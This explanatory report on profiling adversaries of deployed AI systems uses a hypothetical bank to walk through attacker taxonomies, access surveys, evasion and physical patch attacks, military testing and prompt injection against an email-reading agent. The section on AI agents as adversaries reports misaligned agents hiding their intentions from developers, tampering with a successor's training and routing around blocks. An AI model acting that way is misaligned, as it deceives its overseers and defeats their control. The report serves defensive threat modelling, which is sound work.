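Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, separates most of what RAND combines. Zhang wanted AI developers to state in advance which adversaries they have in mind when they test whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers' published policies often rely on undefined phrases such as "well-resourced" (see *Which attacker to plan for*). Specifying the adversary matters most for developers who release a model's weights, since they cannot take them back.

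The taxonomy has six attributes. Five of them have five tiers and one has four, which makes 29.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S): skill with AI models | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls its own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
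| Prior domain knowledge (P): expertise in the harmful field | Uninformed | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Educated: can plan an approach | Skilled: works and solves problems independently | Authoritative: intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person or a cluster of up to four | Group: about 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | Specialized: 12 to 30, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, knowledge that outlasts individual members |
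| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls | Dedicated: its own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large, lasting facilities | (none) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
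| Time horizon (T) | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 24 hours to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

A complete profile has one tier for each attribute, or a range where the assessor is unsure. The table allows 12,500 different profiles, compared with RAND's five levels and Sandia's eight.

Zhang chose the attributes by looking for themes that recur in four bodies of work: RAND's levels, another RAND report on AI and biology, a study of how to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction, and a well-known description of the stages of a cyberattack. For four of the attributes, the tiers come mainly from existing theories. Zhang adapted the technical tiers from a vocabulary that security teams use to exchange information about attackers, and based the knowledge tiers on research into how people acquire skills. For organisation,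 Zhang used a typology of terrorist groups that its creator had applied to 254 cases. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below, starting with informal leadership. The infrastructure tiers mark the points at which an adversary gains access to restricted resources, controls them, and has them on a large scale.

Zhang set the money and time boundaries by looking for clusters in what attackers have spent, then checking them against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the moderate tier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, but cases that expensive are so few that Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

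Zhang used two sources for the time component. One is a database of US terrorism cases, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. About 5% of those 272 plots took less than a day to plan, and the middle half took 20 to 95 days. The other is the security firm Mandiant's record of how long intruders stayed inside a computer system before detection. The median was 14 days in 2025.

Zhang concedes that the first source measures preparation and the second measures what happens after the break-in. Mandiant's figure also depends on how quickly the victim notices, so it is weak evidence of an attacker's patience. The time tiers are best treated as convenient divisions. A bank would do better to set its own time and money tiers from past fraud cases and the prices of fraud tools.

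### Two attackers who are both "moderately capable"

Zhang gives two example profiles. The first, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], describes a radicalised graduate researcher who has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, uses a shared university laboratory, has little money, and has pursued a harmful aim for several months. The second, [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2], describes a criminal group of five people who want money quickly. They have commercial hacking tools, rented infrastructure and moderate funds, but know little about their targets.

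Zhang does not average tiers, and doing so is crude, but it shows how an overall label can hide differences between adversaries. The researcher averages 2.2 and the group 2.5, so "moderately capable" would describe both. Yet the researcher has months and almost no money, while the group has money and no more than a week. The researcher already has the knowledge and would mostly need an AI model's help with planning and logistics, whereas the group would need the model to fill gaps in what it knows. A test that imitated one of them would therefore reveal little about the other.

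Zhang's descriptions in these examples do not quite match the tiers, which is a warning about the method. The researcher is rated S2, which means running one's own copy of a model, but has hardly used AI beyond consumer interfaces, which is the definition of S1. The group is rated S3, but its "intermediate" fluency with AI sounds like S2. It also rents its infrastructure, although its I3 rating requires owning and controlling it. Lowering these three tiers by one changes the averages to 2.0 and 2.2, and the differences in money and time remain.

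If the taxonomy's creator can be off by one tier, two assessors rating the same adversary will sometimes disagree. Zhang judged the taxonomy against a published checklist for taxonomies but did not test whether different people would reach the same profile. If assessors recorded their reason for each tier, a second assessor could at least see where they disagree.

### What to add for attackers of a deployed system

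Zhang's attributes measure only capacity. The descriptions mention the researcher's ideology and the group's greed, but the profiles have no attribute for either. The taxonomy also concerns people who use an AI model to harm someone else, so several attributes need a new meaning when the model is the target. Technical sophistication has to include skill at attacking models as well as using them, and domain knowledge has to mean knowledge of the target, such as what happens at the bank when the live-person score is borderline.

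An adversary profile should have a separate entry for access. Under Zhang's "privileged" infrastructure tier, which covers insider positions and proprietary code, a ring with a login to the bank's servers would get the same rating as one with a login to a university's. For an AI system, the entry should record what the adversary knows about the model, what it can submit, how many attempts it gets, what the system returns, and whether it can reach the training data, the staff or the surrounding software.

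A profile should also cover the adversary's motive, including what it wants, why it would choose this target over an easier one, and what it would lose if caught. Banerjee and Aarne include most of this in their profiles of adversaries who might secretly tamper with leading AI models. States, for example, want military or political advantage and risk diplomatic consequences, while insiders may have a grievance and risk prosecution.

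They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main adversaries because stealing a model's weights or holding a company's data to ransom pays better than planting hidden behaviour in a model. Such criminals may have plenty of skill and money, and only their motive excludes them. By the same reasoning, criminals top the bank's list, since fooling its model leads directly to cash.

With these additions, the bank's three attackers might look like this:

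| | Lone opportunist | Fraud ring | Ring with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One account in another person's name | Many accounts through which to move money | Same as the fraud ring |
| Why this bank | Has a document belonging to one of its customers | No branch visit needed | Same, and the ring has already paid for the model |
| Loss if caught | Arrest | Arrests, and the loss of accounts already open | Same, and the loss of a costly advantage |
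| Access | The app, with a few attempts | The app, with attempts spread over many stolen identities | The app, plus unlimited private attempts on the copy |
| Skill and knowledge | Can use a phone and a printer | Can run video tools, and knows the bank's usual checks | Same, with someone who can work on models |
| People, money and time | One person, under $1,000, one day | Ten people, $50,000, several months | Same, plus the price of the copy |

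The two rings are nearly equal in people, money and time, but they differ in access and the skill to use it. The bank would miss this difference if it recorded only their size and funds.

### Insiders, careless users and hired specialists

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside groups of ten professional hackers. A disgruntled employee has far fewer resources than such a group, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because defending against them takes a comparable investment, although the defences overlap only partly. The shared level makes sense for planning a security budget, but it misleads as a description of the adversary, because the bank could read "OC3" and prepare for hackers while one of its own reviewers approves false applications.

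"Insider" describes a position that people with very different aims can hold. Banerjee and Aarne mention recruits of foreign intelligence services and people with ideological motives or personal grievances. They also distinguish executives, who may be able to override security controls, from junior engineers, who have hands-on access to training data and weights but attract less attention. If a fraud ring bribes the bank's reviewer, the bank should add the reviewer's access to the ring's profile. A reviewer who acts alone needs a separate profile, which would probably list little money, no accomplices, excellent knowledge of the checks, and a job to lose.

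A careless user does not intend harm and is not an adversary. NIST's guide treats such people as non-adversarial threat sources, for which assessors estimate the range of possible effects instead of capability and intent. Their mistakes still belong in the assessment because adversaries exploit them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts they consulted worried about employees letting information slip in casual conversation or conference talks. They raise a similar concern about internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that show restricted material to staff who lack permission to see it. If an engineer at the bank copies the model to a personal laptop, the engineer does not need a profile, but assessors have to change the access entry in the profile of any ring that might steal the laptop.

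Adversaries can hire specialists, so a profile that records only whether they have a skill themselves is incomplete. The Generic Threat Matrix excludes expertise bought from outside from its definition of knowledge. Zhang counts it under financial capacity, which covers whatever an adversary could acquire, including personnel and services. Either classification is reasonable, but an assessor who looks only at the adversary's own skill will underestimate a rich amateur. The assessor can avoid this by asking what the missing skill costs and whether the adversary could afford it and find a seller.

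Mateski and colleagues note that buying knowledge or access can make a group easier to detect, because it has to deal with outsiders. A seller of synthetic video may have no interest in the bank but can make every ring that buys from it more capable. The bank should therefore watch the seller's prices and products even if it never expects the seller to apply for an account.

### Adversaries with mixed levels

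Bodeau and colleagues rate an example adversary, an extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure, at 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. Under Cyber Prep, an organisation may take the highest rating and prepare for a level 5 adversary, or take the lowest and prepare for level 3, provided that it applies the same rule to all its adversaries.

The group chose its victim because the organisation had a reputation for poor security, so the group could use existing attack tools and save its few new ones. A single score of 3 or 5 would leave this out. With three separate ratings and a sentence of explanation, the defender can see that fixing known weaknesses might send the group elsewhere, at least for a time. The defender can also see that the capability rating is the one to watch, since some organisations assume that a determined adversary with modest abilities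 will eventually acquire better ones.

An overall level is useful for choosing a general standard of security. The separate entries are more informative for choosing particular tests or defences, and keeping them takes no extra effort.

### AI agents as adversaries

Banerjee and Aarne's list of adversaries includes misaligned AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own and have developed goals in training that their developers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne worry most that such an agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. The agent would have the opportunity because AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research.

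Three situations can look alike to a defender. When a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank, the criminal is the adversary, and the agent increases the criminal's skill and speed. When someone plants instructions that hijack the bank's own agent, that person is the adversary and can use the agent's permissions. An agent needs its own profile only when it works against its operators without anyone directing it.

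A profile of an AI agent as an adversary would have much in common with a profile of a human one. Its skill depends on the model, and its resources and access depend on what its operators have connected it to, which they can check more easily than they could check a criminal's resources and access. Other entries fit badly. A headcount or a time horizon in weeks means little if one model can run as many copies and work much faster than people, and prosecution would not deter the agent.

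Motive is the hardest entry to fill in. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which AI systems hid their intentions from their developers, so asking the agent is not reliable. They judged that models at the time probably could not attack a successor's training, but might be able to soon. Any profile that relies on such a judgement needs to be reviewed with each new model.

For a defender, it matters most whether an AI agent's behaviour changes in response to safeguards. An agent that finds another route when its operators block the first one calls for the same precautions as an adaptive attacker, even if its goal is unknown. A fault that recurs at a steady rate can be assessed with other accidents. The objection that profiling mistakes a malfunction for an enemy is reasonable in such cases. If an agent deletes a log because its instructions were badly worded, the operators have an ordinary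 fault to fix, and discussing motive would distract them.

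## What the operational environment gives an attacker

An AI system's operational environment is the setting in which an organisation uses it: its users, inputs, connected systems and physical surroundings, and the people with a reason to attack it. The environment largely determines the access recorded in an adversary's profile. A fraudster can hold a printed photo up to a banking app at home, but would find this much harder at an airport gate with an officer watching, even if the bank and the airport used the same face recognition model.

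### From a deployment to its attackers

An assessor can find the plausible attackers of a deployed system by listing every point where people come into contact with it, then asking who can reach each point and which of those people would gain from an attack. Leaving motive until last helps because an organisation can check who has access but can only judge what people want. An assessor who starts with motives will tend to list the criminals the organisation already worries about.

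For the bank, the points of contact are:

- Inputs: the selfies and identity documents that applicants photograph.
- Outputs: the decision that the applicant sees, and the scores that staff see.
- Training data: the bank retrains its live-person model every three months on past applications, so applicants supply some of the data.
- Suppliers: the company that sold the bank its face-comparison model, and the makers of the software libraries in the app.
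- Staff: the reviewers, the engineers, and the help desk that unblocks applicants after too many failures.
- Physical surroundings: the room where the applicant takes the selfie, of which the bank sees only what the camera shows.

Asking who can reach these points, and what they would gain, gives a table like this:

| Actor | Can submit | Can see | Other access | Would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
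| Opportunist with a stolen document | A few selfies | The decision | None | One account |
| Fraud ring | Selfies under many stolen identities | Many decisions to compare | Its past applications may enter the training data | Many accounts |
| Relative or carer of the document's owner | A selfie of the real owner | The decision | The owner's home, papers and phone | An account in the owner's name |
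| Reviewer | Verdicts on doubtful cases | The selfies and both scores | Verdicts become labels in the training data | Bribes |
| Engineer | Anything | Everything | Model files and thresholds | Bribes or revenge |
| Employee of the model's supplier | Test pictures | Scores | A copy of the original model | Money from a ring that wants the copy |

The bank's three attackers did not include a relative or carer, who is easy to miss when thinking only about fraud technology. This person can ask the real owner to look at the phone, and both scores will be high, as they should be for the real owner.

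The assessor can use the last column to rule out some candidates. A phone manufacturer could in principle alter every picture its cameras send to the bank, but it would risk its whole business for a few accounts. The bank can note this and exclude the manufacturer. The assessor can turn each remaining row into a profile by adding skill, money, time and the other attributes.

### How much access outsiders have

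For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners how often outsiders can reach AI systems. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 271 people who work with AI filled it in between April and July 2023, 70 of them only in part. The researchers recruited through social media and online communities for AI engineers, and asked anyone with several projects to describe one. About half of the respondents had models in production.

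The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the training data, queries, model or outputs. A further 25.1% left at least one access question unanswered. Among those who answered every access question, the first two groups made up about 44% and 34%.

Only 4.1% of respondents described conditions for white-box evasion, in which outsiders can obtain the model and submit inputs to it. The figure was 34.6% for black-box evasion, which requires only the ability to submit inputs. The questionnaire counted a company's clients as insiders, along with its staff. Since an attacker can often become a client by signing up, these figures may understate the access a determined outsider could get.

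Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that attacks in research papers needed with the number that practitioners said their systems allowed.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-theft papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
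| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | about 15.5% |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker, because they concentrate on moderate numbers of queries while real systems tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number. But a system with no limit also allows an attack that needs 500 queries. The last three rows add up to about 24% of respondents, whose systems would allow an attack of up to 1,000 queries. That is more than half of the respondents whose systems accepted any queries. Even against a strict limit like the bank's, a ring could spread its queries over many applications. If the bank allows five attempts per application, the ring would need 200 stolen identities to make 1,000 queries.

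The mismatch is wider for training data. Grosse and colleagues drew on a review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered 10% to 30%. Among the respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not reach their training data and 6.6% said it was public. But many of those who said outsiders could not reach their data had collected some of it from public sources, where an outsider could already have tampered with it.

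The public share of the data is only an upper limit on what one attacker could change, since nobody controls the whole web. An attack that requires changing 10% of a large data set is therefore unrealistic for most outsiders. Attacks that require changing very little are more realistic. The researcher who planted text in code repositories that DeepSeek later used must have altered far less than 10% of the data.

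Attackers can also reach a company through its suppliers. Of the respondents, 48.1% took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker who tampers with a model before its release does not need access to the companies that later adopt it.

Respondents' security knowledge made no measurable difference to how much access they gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may explain the variation instead. This supports starting from the deployment, since a company probably opens its system to outsiders when its product requires it.

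The survey relies on what practitioners knew and chose to report, and about three-quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. It reflects early 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, and it excluded people who worked only with such tools. Since then, many companies have released public chatbots, which puts them in the group that lets outsiders both submit queries and see outputs. If a company built its chatbot on a model with published weights, an attacker who identifies that model can also test attacks on a private copy.

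Agents that read email and web pages let more people supply input to a system without opening it, so the 2023 figures are probably too low for products built on language models. They are less likely to be out of date for systems such as a model that checks parts on a factory line.

### Intrusion detection: attacks that have to keep working

A network intrusion detector monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts staff to signs of an attack. Many researchers have shown that small changes to the data can fool detectors that use machine learning. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed studies published since 2022 and found several obstacles that attackers face in practice but not in laboratory experiments.

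The attacker gets no feedback from the detector, because its alerts go to the organisation's staff. Some papers assume an attacker who has broken in far enough to see the detector's decisions. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that such an attacker could try variations until one got through, without needing mathematical optimisation.

Another obstacle, which Mohaisen and Chen described for malware detectors, is that an outsider cannot directly change the measurements the model receives, as many laboratory attacks do. Here, those measurements include the length of a connection and the size of its largest packet. The outsider has to change the traffic to produce the intended values, usually without knowing which measurements the detector uses. Some measurements depend on how the target replies, and others depend on each other. For example, an attacker cannot make a connection last longer while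 shortening all the gaps between its packets.

The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. A receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and changing the content of a malicious request may make it harmless. Phishers have more freedom because a fake website only has to convince a victim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes as simple as removing a logo got fake pages past some detectors.

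elShehaby and Matrawy identify three approaches that might work in practice, each with a drawback. Random padding needs no knowledge of the detector, but sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. Inferring the detector's behaviour from indirect signs, such as response times, takes a long time on the network and gives defenders more chance to notice. An attacker could also train a substitute model, but the study that did this assumed access to half of the target's training data.

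They also tested how quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They built three versions of a detector, each with a different type of model, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of them. The attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of all three. After one daily retraining on newer traffic that contained no attacks of this kind, each version was more than 90% accurate against attacks based on the previous day's model. The experiment covered only three days of one public data set, so it is weak evidence about any particular company's detector, but it suggests that an assessor should ask how old an attacker's copy of a model would be by the time of the attack.

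Testers may still have a reason to assume full access. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy call an attacker with full access highly unrealistic but test against one anyway, reasoning that a design that holds up under harsh assumptions should do at least as well under realistic ones. This argument works only if the test includes the attacks that weaker adversaries would use. All the attacks in the study followed the model's gradients, which indicate the change to the input that does the most damage. The researchers attribute part of their design's success to hiding those gradients, but hiding them would not hinder an attacker who pads traffic at random, a method they consider among the most practical.

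### Physical conditions

Attacks in the physical world have to work despite changes in light, distance and angle, and despite whatever the rest of the system does with the model's output. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars. They recreated three attacks that use stickers to hide a traffic sign from a camera, prepared each on two publicly available models, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Some cars recognised stop signs, some recognised speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations. The team tested each one three times.

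The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested the attacks on unfamiliar academic models. The published rates poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

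Wang and colleagues think that memory in the cars' software is part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, the system stored a sign once it had detected it and kept it until the car had passed the sign's position, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a system has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign, while an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there needs to succeed only once. An attack that works in half of the camera's frames could therefore fail completely at hiding signs but succeed every time at making the car see false ones. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this memory included, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with white-box access.

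The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these figures. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. A faster car would have less time to detect the sign, which might help the attacker, while rain or dusk could help either side. The 6.67% average also combines one car that two of the attacks fooled every time with three that none of them fooled. The average would be misleading when assessing an attacker who wants to harm a particular driver, because that attacker can find out what the person drives. It is more representative for an attacker who wants to disrupt whatever traffic comes past.

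Other researchers report more success. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently deceived a commercial car in real driving, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches kept high success rates in real scenes. These results are consistent with the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which two attacks also worked perfectly on one car, but they make the choice of car and conditions important. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical studies often present isolated successes, which hide how far performance depends on lighting, the scene, and the patch's position and size. *AdvScene* (2026) partly addresses this by reconstructing real places from photographs, then checking whether one fixed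 patch still works under each viewing condition.

The physical setting also determines who can attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the attacker may place patterns only on existing advertising displays, so the possible attackers are people who can get an image onto a roadside display, such as its operator, someone who breaks into its software, or perhaps an advertiser who pays for the space.

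Road conditions make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fix a sticker in place and then wait for cars to approach in whatever light there is. A fraudster applying to the bank can choose the room, the lamp, the phone and the angle, and rehearse with the phone's camera, so the bank should not take reassurance from the low success rates in road tests.

### Military systems

Military systems are well protected, but their adversaries have ample resources and an obvious motive. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, concludes that existing research focuses on attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that these are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. It calls on testers to distinguish the practical attacks of a near-peer adversary, meaning a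 state with comparable forces, from academic ones. It also finds that the usual benchmark data sets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations.

The same chapter warns against taking too much comfort from this. An adversary can develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it, or break into the network first and reach the model that way. It can also use camouflage, concealment and deception to change what the sensors see, without breaking into the network. The committee recommends research with red teams, groups that play the attacker, on two scenarios. In one, the adversary manipulates the surroundings to mislead the model or influence its training, without breaching the military's computers. In the other, the adversary tries to break in and then uses a variety of attacks. The committee also notes that retraining a model on operational data lets the adversary influence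 what the model learns, which is the drawback of the daily retraining that helped the intrusion detectors.

A US Department of Defense manual (DoD, 2024) now requires tests of how well AI-enabled systems survive attack to cover threats of this kind, including data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation" (querying a system to get information out of it). Testers must also keep a set of operationally representative test data that the developers never see. The manual excludes generative AI until procedures for testing it mature.

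DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes a model's robustness from a system's. It considers a system robust if the system avoids unacceptable performance across the entire mission. The guidebook accepts that some of a model's worst failures occur in conditions that rarely arise in operations, and that the risk from these is tolerable. That is reasonable for natural conditions such as weather, but an adversary who discovers a condition that makes the model fail may be able to create it.

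The way an organisation divides its testing can also leave a gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains that a safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a manipulated sensor feed could make it move dangerously, while the cyber specialists scan for conventional vulnerabilities.

AI agents make representative testing harder. In June 2026 the department, by then called the Department of War, announced Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight underlying assumptions that such agents weaken. One is that testers can specify the system's inputs in advance, but an agent may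 choose its sources and tools while it is running. An agent that keeps a memory also becomes somewhat different from the system that the testers examined. Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims, such as that a system works within a bounded mission, and setting conditions under which test evidence expires.

### One language model as a closed tool and as an agent

Civilian agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose the bank uses one licensed language model in two ways. In the lending department, 50 employees type questions and the model answers from the bank's manuals, with no connection to the internet or customer records. In customer service, the model runs as an agent that reads incoming email, searches the web, replies to customers and can change the address on an account.

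| | Closed internal tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply text | Employees, and whoever writes the manuals | Also anyone with an email address, and anyone who can write on a web page the agent opens |
| Who sees the output | The employee who asked | Whoever receives the reply |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited, but under the employee's own name | As many emails as the sender likes, from any number of addresses |
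| Worst result of a successful attack | An employee gets bad advice | The agent sends out customer data or redirects a customer's post |
| Plausible attackers | A disgruntled employee, someone at the supplier | Also fraudsters, and strangers who plant instructions for any agent that comes past |

The model is identical in both cases, so a technical analysis of the model alone would give the same results. The cases differ in who can attempt prompt injection. Someone who edits a public web page could attack the agent without having heard of the bank.

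The first deployment is closed only as long as all its inputs come from inside the bank. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's letter into the tool to get a summary, the applicant has supplied text to the model and stands to gain from a favourable summary. The bank should therefore ask where the text came from as well as who types it in.

Not everyone who can write to the agent can attack it equally well. An attacker's text has to get past the spam filter or be on a page that the agent opens. Feedback also matters, as it does in intrusion detection. If the agent replies automatically, an attacker can send an email, read the answer and adjust the next attempt. If an employee approves each reply, the attacker learns less, and more slowly, and the employee may notice the attack.

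Because the agent chooses which pages to open, the bank cannot complete its list of contact points before the agent goes into use. The bank can restrict the agent to approved sites, or log what the agent reads and update the list from that. The agent's memory is also a concern, since text it stored on Monday could affect how it treats a different customer on Friday.

Once anyone can email the agent, asking who can reach it doesn't rule out many attackers, so the bank has to rely on asking who would gain. That depends mostly on what the agent can do. A fraudster who gets it to change a customer's address might intercept a new bank card, which is worth many attempts. If the bank removed the agent's permission to change addresses, the fraudster would lose that reason to write to it, although the model would be just as easy to mislead.

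## Turning a profile into tests of accuracy and robustness

Testers turn the entries in an adversary profile into test conditions. If the profile of the bank's fraud ring lists a budget of $50,000 and several months to prepare, the testers should try attacks that a team could develop with that money and time. Without such conditions, testers tend to use the attacks they already know.

### Setting the conditions

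In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out a procedure for testing models that separate legitimate inputs from malicious ones:

1. Describe the attack. The tester states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and works out what a rational attacker would do with them.
2. Describe the data under attack. The tester decides what share of the inputs the attacker controls and how the attacker alters them.
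3. Build the test set, with the altered inputs in it. If the attacker can tamper with the training data, the tester alters that as well and trains the model again.
4. Measure the model's performance on this set in the usual way.

The framework includes a checklist for the first step. Under knowledge, the tester records whether the attacker knows the training data, the measurements the model uses, the type of model and its parameters, and whether the attacker gets any feedback from the model. Under capability, the tester records which inputs the attacker can change and by how much, allowing for limits such as the need for a malicious program to still run after the change. The checklist has no entries for time, money or skill, so the tester has to take those from a profile.

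For the bank, the conditions might look like this. The figures are invented, like all the bank's figures in this section.

| Condition | Lone opportunist | Fraud ring | Ring with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What any customer sees in the app | The bank's usual checks, and its decisions on the ring's past applications | Same, plus the model's parameters |
| Permitted means | A photo on paper or on a screen | Also masks and synthetic video | Same, after rehearsal on the copy |
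| Attempts | One application, five selfies | 200 applications a month, five selfies each | Same at the bank, unlimited on the copy |
| Time | One day | Three months | Three months |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000, plus the price of the copy |
| Testers | People with no special skill | People who can already use video tools | Same, plus a machine-learning specialist |

The bank can fill in parts of the table with confidence because it sets the number of selfies and knows what its app reveals. It can only estimate the ring's money, time and skill. If it is unsure whether the ring has $10,000 or $50,000, its testers can run the test at both amounts, and may find that the difference hardly matters.

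Testers' skill can distort a result in either direction. Leading researchers who imitate the opportunist will do better than any real opportunist unless the rules limit them to simple photos. If the bank's office staff imitate the ring, they will probably make poor videos, and the model will look more robust than it is.

### Choosing attacks that fit

These conditions usually leave several possible attacks. Testers should start with the cheapest, because a real attacker has no reason to pay for synthetic video if a printed photo works. When an attack fails, testers should find out why and change it, as an adaptive attacker would, until they run out of attempts, time or money.

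ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes, describes one way to search for attacks that work (second edition, ISO, 2023; adopted by the Czech standards body as ISO, 2024). Evaluators first try a range of fakes, then test much more thoroughly any that fooled the system. If one of these falls short of the chosen success threshold, they try to improve how they make it or present it to the sensor. In the strictest version, an attack counts as successful once it has worked twice.

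Testers should receive only the feedback that the attacker would receive. The bank tells applicants only whether it has accepted them, so the ring uses up an application and a stolen identity each time it learns something. If the bank shows its testers the live-person score after every selfie, they will learn much faster than the ring could. Testers who imitate the ring working with a copy of the model should see every score, because the ring can read the scores from its copy.

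### Curves over a budget

A test at a single attack budget doesn't show how the system would perform against an attacker with a larger one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, recommends repeating the test at increasing attack strength and plotting the system's performance at each step. The resulting security evaluation curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

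Biggio, Fumera and Roli drew such curves for eight spam filters, which combined two types of model with four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They assumed an attacker who knew each filter completely and could change a limited number of words in every spam message, either by disguising words typical of spam or adding words typical of ordinary mail.

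When no words in a message could be changed, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so a designer could have picked any of them. As the limit on changed words rose, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter stayed clearly ahead throughout. Once the limit reached 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, every spam message got through.

Suppose the bank is comparing its current model with a possible replacement. Its testers imitate the fraud ring with increasingly large budgets and measure each model's accuracy under attack, which is the share of fraudulent applications the model refuses.

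| Ring's spending | Current model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100, for printed photos | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| $1,000 | 98% | 99% |
| $10,000 | 93% | 91% |
| $50,000 | 88% | 70% |

The replacement would look better in a test that stopped at $1,000. But it would accept 30% of fraudulent applications from a ring that spends its full $50,000, compared with 12% for the current model.

Each attacker needs a separate curve, because different attackers get different results from the same money. A fraud ring that can practice on a copy of the model will probably get more from $10,000 than one that learns only from the bank's refusals. The budget on the horizontal axis should also measure something that burdens the attacker. The number of changed words is only a rough measure of the burden on a spammer, since the changes take little work and mainly matter if they make the message less persuasive.

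### Attack potential

Biometric testing has the most developed rules for matching the effort in a test to the effort of an attacker. Many of them come from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluators rate an attack by its attack potential, the effort that goes into preparing the attack and carrying it out. ISO lists five factors in the calculation:

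- Time: how long the attack takes to prepare and carry out.
- Expertise: how skilled the attacker has to be.
- Knowledge of the product: how much the attacker has to know about its design.
- Window of opportunity: how much access to the product the attack requires.
- Equipment: what tools and materials the attacker needs.

A printed photo scores low on all five factors, since anyone with a printer can make one in minutes. An attack rehearsed on a copy of the bank's model needs expertise and closely guarded knowledge, but little access to the bank itself. ISO (2020), a related standard on biometric tests under the Common Criteria, has an annex with worked examples of the calculation.

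The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels. At higher levels, evaluators search for weaknesses more rigorously and carry out attacks of higher potential, so the level helps determine how much effort testers make. But attack potential measures only the effort an attack takes, not whether anyone would make that effort. The bank still needs its profiles to choose the level, because tests that take no more effort than printing a photo would cover the opportunist but miss both rings.

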